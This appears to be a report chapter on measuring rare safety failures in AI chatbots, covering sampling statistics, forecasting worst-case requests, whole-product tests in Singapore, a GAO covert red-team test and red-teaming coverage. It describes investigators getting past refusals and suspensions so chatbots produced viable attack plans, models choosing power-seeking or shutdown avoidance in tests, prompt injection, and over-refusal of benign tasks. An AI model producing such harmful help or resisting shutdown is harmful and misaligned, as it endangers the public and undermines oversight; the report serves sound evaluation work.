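Within one category, the threshold allows one bad answer in 1,000. Even if a system gives no bad answers, the upper bound on its true rate is 0.3%, and a system with a true rate of 0.3% would still be graded Excellent about one time in five. Showing a rate below 0.1% in every category would take about 36,000 prompts with no bad answers, three times as many prompts as the benchmark uses. These figures assume the prompts are independent, but MLCommons let its suppliers write some as variants of others.

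Errors by the judge matter even more at such low rates. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error in the scores. They designed their judge to miss as few bad answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many good ones. If it flagged one good answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe system would, on average, be recorded as having all the failures it is allowed.

MLCommons sets the lower grades relative to a reference, which it builds from the two best-scoring small open models. A system is "Very Good" if its rate of bad answers is at most half the reference's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good". A buyer who sees such a grade should ask for the actual percentage of bad answers, since the grade would change if the reference models improved.

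### One refusal and many attempts

So far, this report has counted each request as a pass or a failure, but a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that sending it once produces a given behaviour. A test that sends each request once can't distinguish a probability of 1% from zero, because it will almost certainly record a refusal in both cases.

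Angell and colleagues measured how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

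Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for about 63% of requests. People would need to read a sample of the flagged answers before anyone relied on the highest figures.

Sampling a few answers to each prompt is enough to identify a model's usual response. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label from 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and with three answers the agreement rose to 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. But an estimate that settles at zero can still be wrong, because after 50 answers without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on a prompt's elicitation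 probability is still 5.8%.

Small probabilities add up over many attempts. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. After 299 attempts it is 95%. The same calculation gives Kaur's figure of 299 clean tests needed to show a failure rate below 1%.

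The chance of at least one success is the same whether one person tries a request 100 times or 100 people try it once each, but a limit on repeated attempts from one account can stop only the single person. When the requests differ, the chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. In their experiments, it could be high even when no single request had a high elicitation probability.

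### Forecasting the worst request

A popular product receives far more requests than anyone can test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a four-step method to predict the worst request among tens of thousands from a test of a few hundred.

The first step is to estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request. The direct way is to send each request many times and count the harmful answers.

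Second, convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, 0.001 becomes −1.93 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. The reason for this odd-looking formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for many distributions the logarithm of S falls along a nearly straight line once ψ is high enough:

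log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Third, the researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 requests, these scores range from roughly the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000.

Fourth, extend the line. Among n requests, the worst should be about a 1-in-n case, so set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

For example, suppose that the worst of 1,000 test requests has an elicitation probability of 0.001, the tenth-worst has 0.0001, and the rest of the top ten fall on the line between them. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then adds about 0.29 to the highest score. The forecast is 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 2% for the worst of 100,000. So even though no test request worked more than once in 1,000 tries, the developer should expect 100,000 user requests to include one that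 works about once in 50.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. As a baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

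The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When the team extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten and an error of 2 means a factor of 100. The last two rows are for forecasts from 1,000 requests.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
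|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, probably because the others missed by a very wide margin. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, at under 0.02 on average. But the difference would matter to a developer who needs to know whether a request works once in a million tries or once in a thousand.

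The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight-line method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so even its forecasts are not a reliable ceiling. Jones and colleagues did not give margins of error for their forecasts but suggest adding them in future work.

Most of these results also rely on a proxy for harm. Counting harmful answers across millions of samples would have taken too much computation, so the team usually calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or one key word within it. This measure misses the many other ways a model can word the same dangerous information.

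In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers did sample whole answers, 100 or 500 per request, and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The forecasts were close, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time. An answer can contain the key word and still be useless, so this check is also a proxy.

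The method also worked for behaviour that no user asks for. The team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

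In all these tests, the requests used to make the forecast came from the same source as the later ones. If customers start using a product for something new, the line fitted to last month's requests may no longer apply. Unlike determined attackers, the simulated ones did not learn from refusals and change their approach. The largest jump in scale was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of requests, but they lacked the resources to check.

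For a buyer, the main obstacle is the first step, estimating the elicitation probabilities. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests takes 100,000 calls to the model, and a request that works once in 1,000 tries will usually produce no harmful answers in 100. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from the copy and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. The vendor may have that access, but the retailer doesn't.

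*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on the forecasting method by fine-tuning models so that a small test would forecast their worst failures more accurately. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) places the method among several recent ways of estimating rare failures, and notes that simulations based on real traffic also become less precise when a failure is rare enough.

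### Measuring the harm beneath a refusal

When a model generates text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (October 2026) used these probabilities to calculate how likely a harmful answer was after a test had recorded a refusal. Their method, bounded continuation analysis, builds a tree of the ways an answer could begin. It keeps at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stops after eight steps. A judge model labels the resulting beginnings, and the method adds up the probabilities of those labelled harmful.

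The team applied this to 100 harmful requests and four open models. All four refused every request when they gave only their most likely answer, so an ordinary test would have scored them equally. The estimated probability of starting to give a harmful answer was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. If these estimates are right, Mistral would do so about one time in five, and Llama about one time in 500.

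Kapoor and colleagues checked the method on 540 prompts per model, made by combining 30 of the requests with 18 jailbreak templates. They sampled 100 full answers to each prompt and had a different judge label the answers. Prompts with a higher calculated probability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Testers can therefore use the probabilities to decide where to look first, but not as reliable failure rates. After eight tokens, about half a sentence, an answer that apologises and then complies may still look safe. The tree also leaves out unlikely beginnings, where very rare failures would be.

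### Deciding when to stop testing

Testers who can't run 30,000 requests may be tempted to watch the results come in and stop when they look good. This invalidates the ordinary 95% bound, which assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. With Bayesian methods, testers can check the results as they go. They start with a range of plausible failure rates and update it after every answer. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after r failures in n tests the updated range follows a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution. After 200 tests with no failures, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1.5%, almost the same figure as before. This result depends on the starting assumption, which testers should report.

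*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this updating to choose which prompt to send next, favouring those whose results are still uncertain. On a benchmark that compares two chatbots' answers, this method cut the number of samples by more than half. It saved almost no samples when estimating how many of 100 harmful requests GPT-4o mini would refuse more than 95% of the time, because the model refused most of them nearly always, and confirming that for each one takes many samples in any order. The repeated samples did show a 90% probability that there was at least one request that the model refused less than 2% of the time, a problem that an average would hide.

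*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, provides a rule for ending the test. By default, testing stops when the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 answers each, the rule would have cut the number of answers needed by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by only 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the ranges can be too narrow. In one set of simulations, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

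A range of five points is also far too wide for rare failures, since it could run from 0% to almost 5%. Pilditch makes the rule five times stricter when the measured rate is below 1%, but none of the nine trials had a rate that low. Under the simple Beta model, the stricter rule would let testing stop after about 350 clean answers, when failure rates of up to 1% would still be plausible. To rule out a leak of customer data in more than one conversation in 10,000, the retailer would have to set a much narrower range, which would require about 35,000 clean answers.

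## Testing the whole product: applications in Singapore's government

Most of the tests described so far send requests to a model with little or nothing built around it, but the other parts of a product can change its answers. In 2025, Goh and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) published a method for testing the whole product. They had tried it on two chatbots that were about to open to the public.

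### One agency's list of harms

The team starts with published lists of AI risks and with relevant laws, and keeps the risks that its own applications could plausibly cause. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then check the list. Two harms get separate entries only if the organisation would deal with them differently. GovTech's list has three parts:

- undesirable content, such as hateful, sexual or violent text and help with crime;
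- specialised advice on law, money or medicine, because people may give a government chatbot's answer more authority than it deserves;
- political content, which could make the civil service look partisan.

Much of this would not belong on a general list. One of the team's example prompts is "List out the top 10 stocks to invest in now". Answering it is acceptable for a general-purpose assistant but a failure for a government chatbot. The list also varies by application. For example, the tests on medical advice are left out for a biology tutor because its pupils need answers about medicine.

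GovTech's list has no entry for ordinary wrong answers, such as the wrong deadline for a benefit claim. These may be the most common failure of a public-service chatbot, so a good score on the list would leave a large gap in the evidence that the chatbot is safe.

### Writing, running and reading the tests

Each test prompt targets one harm and has to be unambiguous, which rules out "How to beat someone" because it could be about chess. The prompts also have to sound local, so some are in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and those about hateful content are based on the groups that Singaporean law protects. Goh and colleagues wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts, then put them into attack templates to make 33,600 harder ones, or 21 for each basic prompt. If the correlation between results for versions of the same prompt were 0.1, the design effect would be 3, and the 33,600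 prompts would provide about as much information as 11,200 independent ones.

The developers give the testers a single API for the complete application. The testers send prompts and read replies without looking at its components, and a judge then labels each reply. Goh and colleagues often treat a refusal as the safe outcome, since a general safety filter doesn't account for the topics a particular application should avoid. In their example, a refund chatbot replies kindly and sensibly to a message about self-harm. A filter would pass the reply, but the company may want its chatbot to avoid the subject because of legal liability. Avoiding it protects the company more clearly than it protects the customer, who may need at least a helpline number. A judge that only checks for refusals can't distinguish a helpful refusal from a curt one.

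The safety score is the share of replies that the judge labels safe, broken down by type of harm. The team uses its first result as a baseline and has people read the failures to decide which are tolerable.

Goh and colleagues did not publish the two chatbots' names or scores. They report that the chatbots responded notably differently because of their configurations and contexts, and that the tests exposed problems early enough for the developers to deal with them before release. Outsiders can't check this. The tests were also meant to cover only simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user, and the researchers left conversations of several messages for later work.

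### Outside testers and the companies they tested

GovTech was testing its own products, whereas the Global AI Assurance Pilot used outside testers. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, a bank's email writer and several chatbots. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) explains how the pairs worked but gives no results, because the organisers chose not to see them. The pilot is therefore evidence about how to test applications, but not about how safe these applications were.

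Deciding what to test took much of the time. The deployers worried most about accuracy, ahead of content safety, and the testers rarely found a ready-made benchmark that suited the application. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Most ended up with a few hundred test cases, too few to establish that a failure is rare, as the previous section showed. Fourteen pairs used a language model as a judge, usually with people checking a sample of its labels.

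The testers also learned to check an application's intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital's summariser reads medical reports and recommends when a patient should come back. Its testers compared the final recommendation with a doctor's. They separately checked whether the model had extracted the correct facts and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline. A wrong polyp count can invalidate an otherwise complete summary, so an average quality score could hide a serious error.

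In a guest contribution to the pilot's report, a testing company wrongly states that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the voluntary guidance that grew out of the pilot, repeats the error.

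### Changi Airport's chatbot, part by part

AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), it filters the question, retrieves airport information, has a language model write a reply, and reviews the reply before sending it. The airport has not published the chatbot's failures, so the airport examples below are hypothetical.

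A system prompt that instructs the model to answer only from the retrieved pages, and to say when they don't contain the answer, can prevent an invented time for the last train, while one that only instructs it to be helpful may encourage a guess. Resaro, a testing firm that took part in the pilot, found that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests depending on how the prompt was structured and the field the model was used in.

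Retrieved documents supply facts that the model never learned, such as this week's opening hours, and an out-of-date page will make a good model give a wrong answer. They can also lead a model to answer a harmful question it would otherwise refuse. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia pages. Gemma-3-12B gave the correct harmful answer 25.7% of the time with no documents, 74.9% with a set of pages that included the answer, and 2.0% with random harmless pages. For AskMax, the equivalent would be an internal security document that someone had added to the collection by mistake.

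The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five on its own, but the least safe when the pages contained the answer. A buyer who compared two products by their models' refusal rates could therefore choose the less safe one.

A filter might stop an abusive reply that the model would otherwise have sent. It might also block a traveller's question about whether a kitchen knife can go in checked luggage, which the model alone would have answered. Neither of AskMax's filters is designed to catch a wrong gate number.

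Conversation history matters when a traveller mentions a connection from Terminal 2 and asks, five messages later, where to eat. A product that keeps the earlier message can suggest somewhere nearby. But if her flight has since moved to another terminal and the product still relies on that message, it will send her to the wrong place. A test that sends the model each message in isolation can't reveal either outcome.

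Two firms tested AskMax in copies of the live system. PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories of harm and measured how many steps it took to get a bad reply. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and looked for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal. Its judge checked for invented facts by splitting each reply into separate claims and comparing them with the airport's documents. This method is sensible, but it would pass a reply that repeats an error in those documents. The airport published no scores, and AI Verify Foundation notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust" in a public-service chatbot.

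When a test of the whole product finds a failure, IMDA recommends testing the parts, either one at a time or by removing a part and rerunning the test. It suggests testing the parts even after good results, because an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still produce the right answer by luck.

### Wrong answers in a polite tone

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024 Colin Lecher reported on its wrong answers in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, for the news site The Markup. The chatbot had told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, though both are generally illegal in New York.

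The questions were legitimate and the answers were polite, so a refusal benchmark would have found nothing wrong. But a landlord who believed the chatbot could have broken the law, and a tenant who had never used it could have lost their home as a result. The city's name on the page made the answers easier to believe. Such answers belong in a safety test, as fraud schemes do, because people get hurt when the product gives them.

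To test for wrong answers, someone who knows the rules has to write questions with known answers and grade the replies. Some questions should have no answer in the product's documents. GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* asks such questions about Singapore's policies on immigration, pension savings, health insurance and driving. It measures how often a model declines to answer and how often the answers it does give are right. A high refusal rate is a good result on these questions, but it would be over-refusal if the documents contained the answers.

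### Safeguards that raise some failure rates

A buyer can learn what a product's safeguards contribute by running the same tests on the product and on the bare model inside it. AIDX, another testing firm in the pilot, did this for Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot from the Malaysian company Fourtitude. AIDX turned 68 prompts from Fourtitude into 680 attacks and sent them to both the chatbot and the model. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) reports that the chatbot was safer than the model, but shows the results only in disguised form.

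An experiment from November 2026 does provide numbers, and they are less reassuring. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) at Intel built safeguards around a model without retraining it. The safeguards check each request against a list of patterns, add safety instructions to the system prompt, mark outside documents as material the model should not obey, and can replace a dangerous reply with a refusal. A second model analyzed the failures and proposed changes to the safeguards. The team kept a change only if it reduced harm or over-refusal on a separate set of prompts without making the other noticeably worse.

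They developed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and then also tried them on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The test had 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Haiku went through it three times with and without the safeguards, and Codex once. These are the results that matter most here:

| Failure | Items | Haiku, bare | Haiku, with safeguards | Codex, bare | Codex, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
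| Fulfils a harmful request | 75 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| Follows a prompt injection | 25 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Refuses a benign task that needs tools | 12 | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Codex, harmful answers rose from one (1.3%) to eight (10.7%). None of the before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant, so chance could explain the differences. Khan and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. To reduce over-refusal on Haiku, the safeguards had come to include instructions not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms. Haiku then wrote persuasive political misinformation, which was not on the list and which it had refused to write before. Codex had no over-refusal to reduce, so the instructions would have had only a harmful effect on it.

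The injection figures have a different problem, which the team found when it read the failures from a later round. The judge had counted many summaries as obeying a planted instruction when they only mentioned it. With a corrected judge and 290 new items, Codex followed no injections, with or without safeguards. Revised safeguards did no harm overall in that test. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.8% to 0.5% on Haiku and from 2.3% to 1.9% on Codex, though again neither change was significant.

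Finally, the team ran the revised version on six models with 300 new items. It clearly helped the two models with the highest rates of unsafe answers, cutting those rates from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%. The differences for the other four could be due to chance, and one of those models got slightly worse. Even the two improvements come from a set of 18 comparisons, with no correction for making that many. A vendor's list of safeguards is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the same filters and instructions may work differently if the vendor moves its assistant to another model.

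### Comparing products that had different tests

Tailored tests make it hard for a buyer to compare products. If one vendor reports 97% on its own list of harms and another reports 92% on a different list, the buyer can't tell which product is safer, since the first vendor may have written easier prompts. Testers in the pilot asked for standards for this reason, and Singapore AISI lists comparing results across deployments as an unsolved problem.

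The usual reply is to combine shared tests with local ones. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for common situations, such as AILuminate for content that is harmful in a Western context, and custom tests for the rest. GovTech's benchmark goes further and runs the same Singaporean harmful prompts through a general chatbot, a career adviser, a physics tutor and a writer of job descriptions. Shared tests can also cover service quality. The Star's *Study highlights shortcomings in M'sian chatbots* (2026) reports that the consultancy Entermind put 24 customer-service chatbots through the same 26 pass-or-fail tests.

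This answers only part of the objection. Core tests can be used to compare products only on the harms they share, and IMDA offers no core benchmark for data leaks or biased decisions because both depend too much on the application. Vendors can also train on core tests that are public. Better testers would help with the tests specific to each application, and the AI Verify Foundation planned to start accrediting testing firms by the third quarter of 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

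A regulator that oversees hundreds of different products needs the shared core. The retailer has an easier problem because it is choosing between a few vendors for one job. It can write a single local test, using its own refund rules and customers' questions, and run it on every vendor's complete product with the same judge. The retailer could compare the results directly, although they would mean little to a hospital.

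## Red teaming and its coverage: the US covert test of four chatbots

A fixed list of tests can find only the failures its writers thought of. Red teamers work without such a list, or depart from it when they see a promising lead. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly red-teamed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four gave its investigators information that could help someone plan a serious attack.

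### How GAO ran the test

GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). One was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO tested the four products that were most used as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The published results label them Platforms A to D without revealing which product is which.

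GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814) on 18 November 2026. Its investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. They overcame those safeguards every time and got the information from each platform in less than 12 hours. Brinsa (2026) adds in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that GAO had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a usable result.

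One company suspended the undercover account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Late suspension may still stop a user from getting more information, but it doesn't stop them from using what they already have.

GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to judge whether the information was viable. The experts included a bomb squad commander and, as Brinsa reports, a specialist from an association of electric companies. GAO considered information viable if a person could probably carry out plans made with it, even if the attack might not succeed. The investigators found some factual mistakes in the material, and they did not check every step because of safety and time constraints.

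The companies mostly replied that they keep improving their products. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify GAO's results. Anthropic also accepted that people who try hard enough can make an AI product give harmful answers. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings for January 2027.

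According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three that fell short of its current policies. By that count about 99% of the responses passed, yet GAO judged that the information it got from ChatGPT was viable. Both could be right, because the three bad responses may have contained most of the important information, or the acceptable ones may have been unacceptable in combination. Scale AI's graders guard against the second possibility by rating whole conversations as well as single answers.

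### What four successes in four attempts show

The test shows that each product could fail in this way within 12 hours in spring 2026. Covert testing is meant to show that such failures are possible. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes an earlier team that tested federal agencies undercover to identify vulnerabilities. An investigator who talks their way into a secure building once has found a vulnerability, whatever the success rate.

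The test is much weaker evidence of how often such attempts work, because GAO ran it only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Let p be the chance that a team like GAO's succeeds against a given product within the time limit. By the 95% standard used earlier, one success in one attempt is compatible with any p above 5%. If p were the same for all four products, four successes in four attempts would be compatible with any p above 47%, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. But the products probably differ, and the investigators may have applied what they learned from one to the next. The result is therefore decent evidence that a patient team could often get past the safeguards in this group of products, but weak evidence about any one of them. It provides no rate for ordinary users, because few of them are trying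 to get past the safeguards.

The results also don't show which of the four chatbots is safest. GAO identified the products only by letter, and even with their names, a buyer would have just one test of each, with two different tasks split among the four.

The hardest question is how much the chatbots added to what was already public. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and says the chatbots made the difference by assembling it within hours rather than weeks or months. That speed could matter a great deal, but research, surveillance and expert interviews cannot measure how much the chatbots contributed. Measuring this properly would require a comparison group of similar people attempting the same task with only a search engine, with experts grading both groups' work without knowing which was which.

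The companies say they have since changed their models and safeguards. Only a repeat of the test would show whether those changes worked.

### Who does the searching

In an earlier report, GAO noted that developers say they use a wide range of experts for red teaming, in fields such as cybersecurity and responsible AI. Experienced testers who are free to choose what to try are good at finding new kinds of failure, especially ones that appear only after a long conversation. Because they follow hunches, their work is hard to repeat or count. They are also expensive, and they tend to look where they have found failures before. A team of English-speaking security researchers, for example, may never think to ask a chatbot about a bereavement refund.

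Members of the public are more varied. At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, about 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. A crowd like that finds clumsy stereotypes, invented facts and bad advice on everyday subjects, because those are the subjects its members ask about. But most people try for only a short time. When Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly 39,000 attacks from paid crowdworkers in 2022, a minority of the workers wrote most of them. Most people also can't judge technical answers, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct.

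Domain specialists find failures that others would not recognise, and can tell whether a failure matters. For example, OpenAI reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, in the product around the model rather than the model itself. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of systems the agent had access to. The center's specialists first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and only realised how serious they were after further analysis. A tester who knew language models but not computer security might have stopped at the first conclusion, or missed the flaws altogether.

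Specialists' findings also depend on how much access the vendor gives them. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found one especially severe jailbreak, and that the company concluded deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries. A buyer who reads that outside experts found nothing should ask whether they had more access than an ordinary account provides.

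Scripted tests are the easiest to repeat and to compare across versions, but they are poor at finding new problems, as GAO's test shows. According to Brinsa, the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, and these did not get past the safeguards on any of the four platforms. All four would have passed if the test had ended there.

Testers can also have one model write the attacks and another judge the replies. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, used this method to find tens of thousands of offensive replies from a single chatbot. No team of people could write and read at that rate, so automation is well suited to finding failures that occur once in several thousand tries. However, a model rewarded for every successful attack tends to produce many versions of the same one unless its designers also reward variety. A large number of successes can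 then reflect only a few different problems. The search also misses any harm that the judging model can't detect.

These methods work best together. For example, a specialist finds one failure, a model generates 500 variations that show how far the failure extends, and testers add the worst ones to a scripted test that they run on every later version.

### A grid of what to test

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the testers actually tried. To estimate it, they need a list of the situations, which they can build by combining the features that might change the product's behaviour. Here is a modest version for the retailer's assistant:

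| Dimension | Values | Number | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Refund fraud, leaked customer data, invented policy, abusive reply, unsafe product advice, poor response to distress | 6 | 6 |
| User | Ordinary customer, angry customer, fraudster, child | 4 | 24 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Yoruba | 5 | 120 |
| Conversation length | One message, ten, fifty | 3 | 360 |
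| Product feature | Chat only, order lookup, refunds, email inbox | 4 | 1,440 |

At ten minutes a conversation, trying every combination once would take one person 240 hours, or six working weeks. To show that the failure rate is below 1% for every combination, the testers would need 299 failure-free conversations for each, or about 430,000 in total. A sixth language would add 288 combinations, and a voice version of the assistant would double the number of combinations.

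Testers can delete cells that make no sense, such as a child who works through the company's inbox. For the rest, they can use a shortcut from software engineering and make sure that every *pair* of values occurs together at least once. For this grid, 30 well-chosen conversations are enough. They would include at least one in Portuguese about leaked data, one in Portuguese with order lookup, and one about leaked data with order lookup. But the 30 conversations might never combine all three conditions, so testers could miss a failure in which the assistant reveals addresses only when all three hold.

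The retailer should therefore spend most of its remaining time on cells with severe harm or heavy traffic, and record the cells it leaves empty. GAO's test would fill roughly one cell per product in a grid like this. The investigators' rule was to stop each test at the first usable result, so they had no reason to look for a second kind of failure.

Even a full grid can overstate coverage, because each cell contains an unlimited number of possible conversations and the grid leaves out any harm that nobody has thought of.

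### Estimating what remains unseen

The testers' own log offers some help with the unknown. If nearly every new failure is of a kind they have already seen, they have probably found most of the common kinds. If new kinds keep turning up, they haven't. Alan Turing and I. J. Good put this into a formula, which Good published in 1953. Let N be the number of failures so far and f₁ the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Then

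chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁ / N

Suppose the retailer's testers log 40 failures in the first week and sort them into 12 types, eight of which have occurred only once. The estimate is 8/40, so about one in five of the next failures would be of a new type. By the end of the fourth week they have logged 200 failures of 22 types, only four of which have occurred once, and the estimate has dropped to 4/200, or 2%.

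A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of types still missing. With f₂ as the number of types that have occurred exactly twice,

unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If two types have occurred twice, the estimate is 4² / (2 × 2), or at least four more types to find. The two results are compatible because the missing types would be rare. The 2% is a share of failures, though, so a leaked customer database counts no more than a clumsy reply.

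Both formulas assume that the failures are something like a random sample, but red teamers don't sample at random. A tester who finds a weakness will often try it ten more times, which raises N without adding a type and makes the search look more complete than it is. An automated attacker that keeps reusing one idea has the same effect. A tester who avoids repeating known failures makes the search look less complete than it is. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type. If it groups "invented refund deadline" and "invented warranty" under "wrong policy", there are fewer single occurrences, and the estimate falls without any more testing.

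The estimate also applies only to the search that produced it. A new tester, an added tool or a model update can lead to a series of new types after weeks of repeats. The estimate is still worth plotting, preferably with a separate curve for each team and each method. When the curve for English-speaking experts flattens, another week of their work is unlikely to find much, and the money would be better spent on people who search differently.

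### The same request in another language

Testing in other languages is an obvious way for red teams to search differently. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) sent harmful requests in 23 languages to three small open models. They grouped the languages by their share of a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in the ten most common languages, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in six languages with little text online, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba.

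| Model | Refused, ten high-resource languages | Refused, six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |

If a model received 95% of its harmful requests in the first group of languages and 5% in the second, its overall refusal rate would be 85.7%. That is only about two points below its rate for the first group, so the average would almost completely hide the lower rate for the second. The true refusal rates may be somewhat lower than the table shows, because the judge misclassified answers as refusals more often than the reverse.

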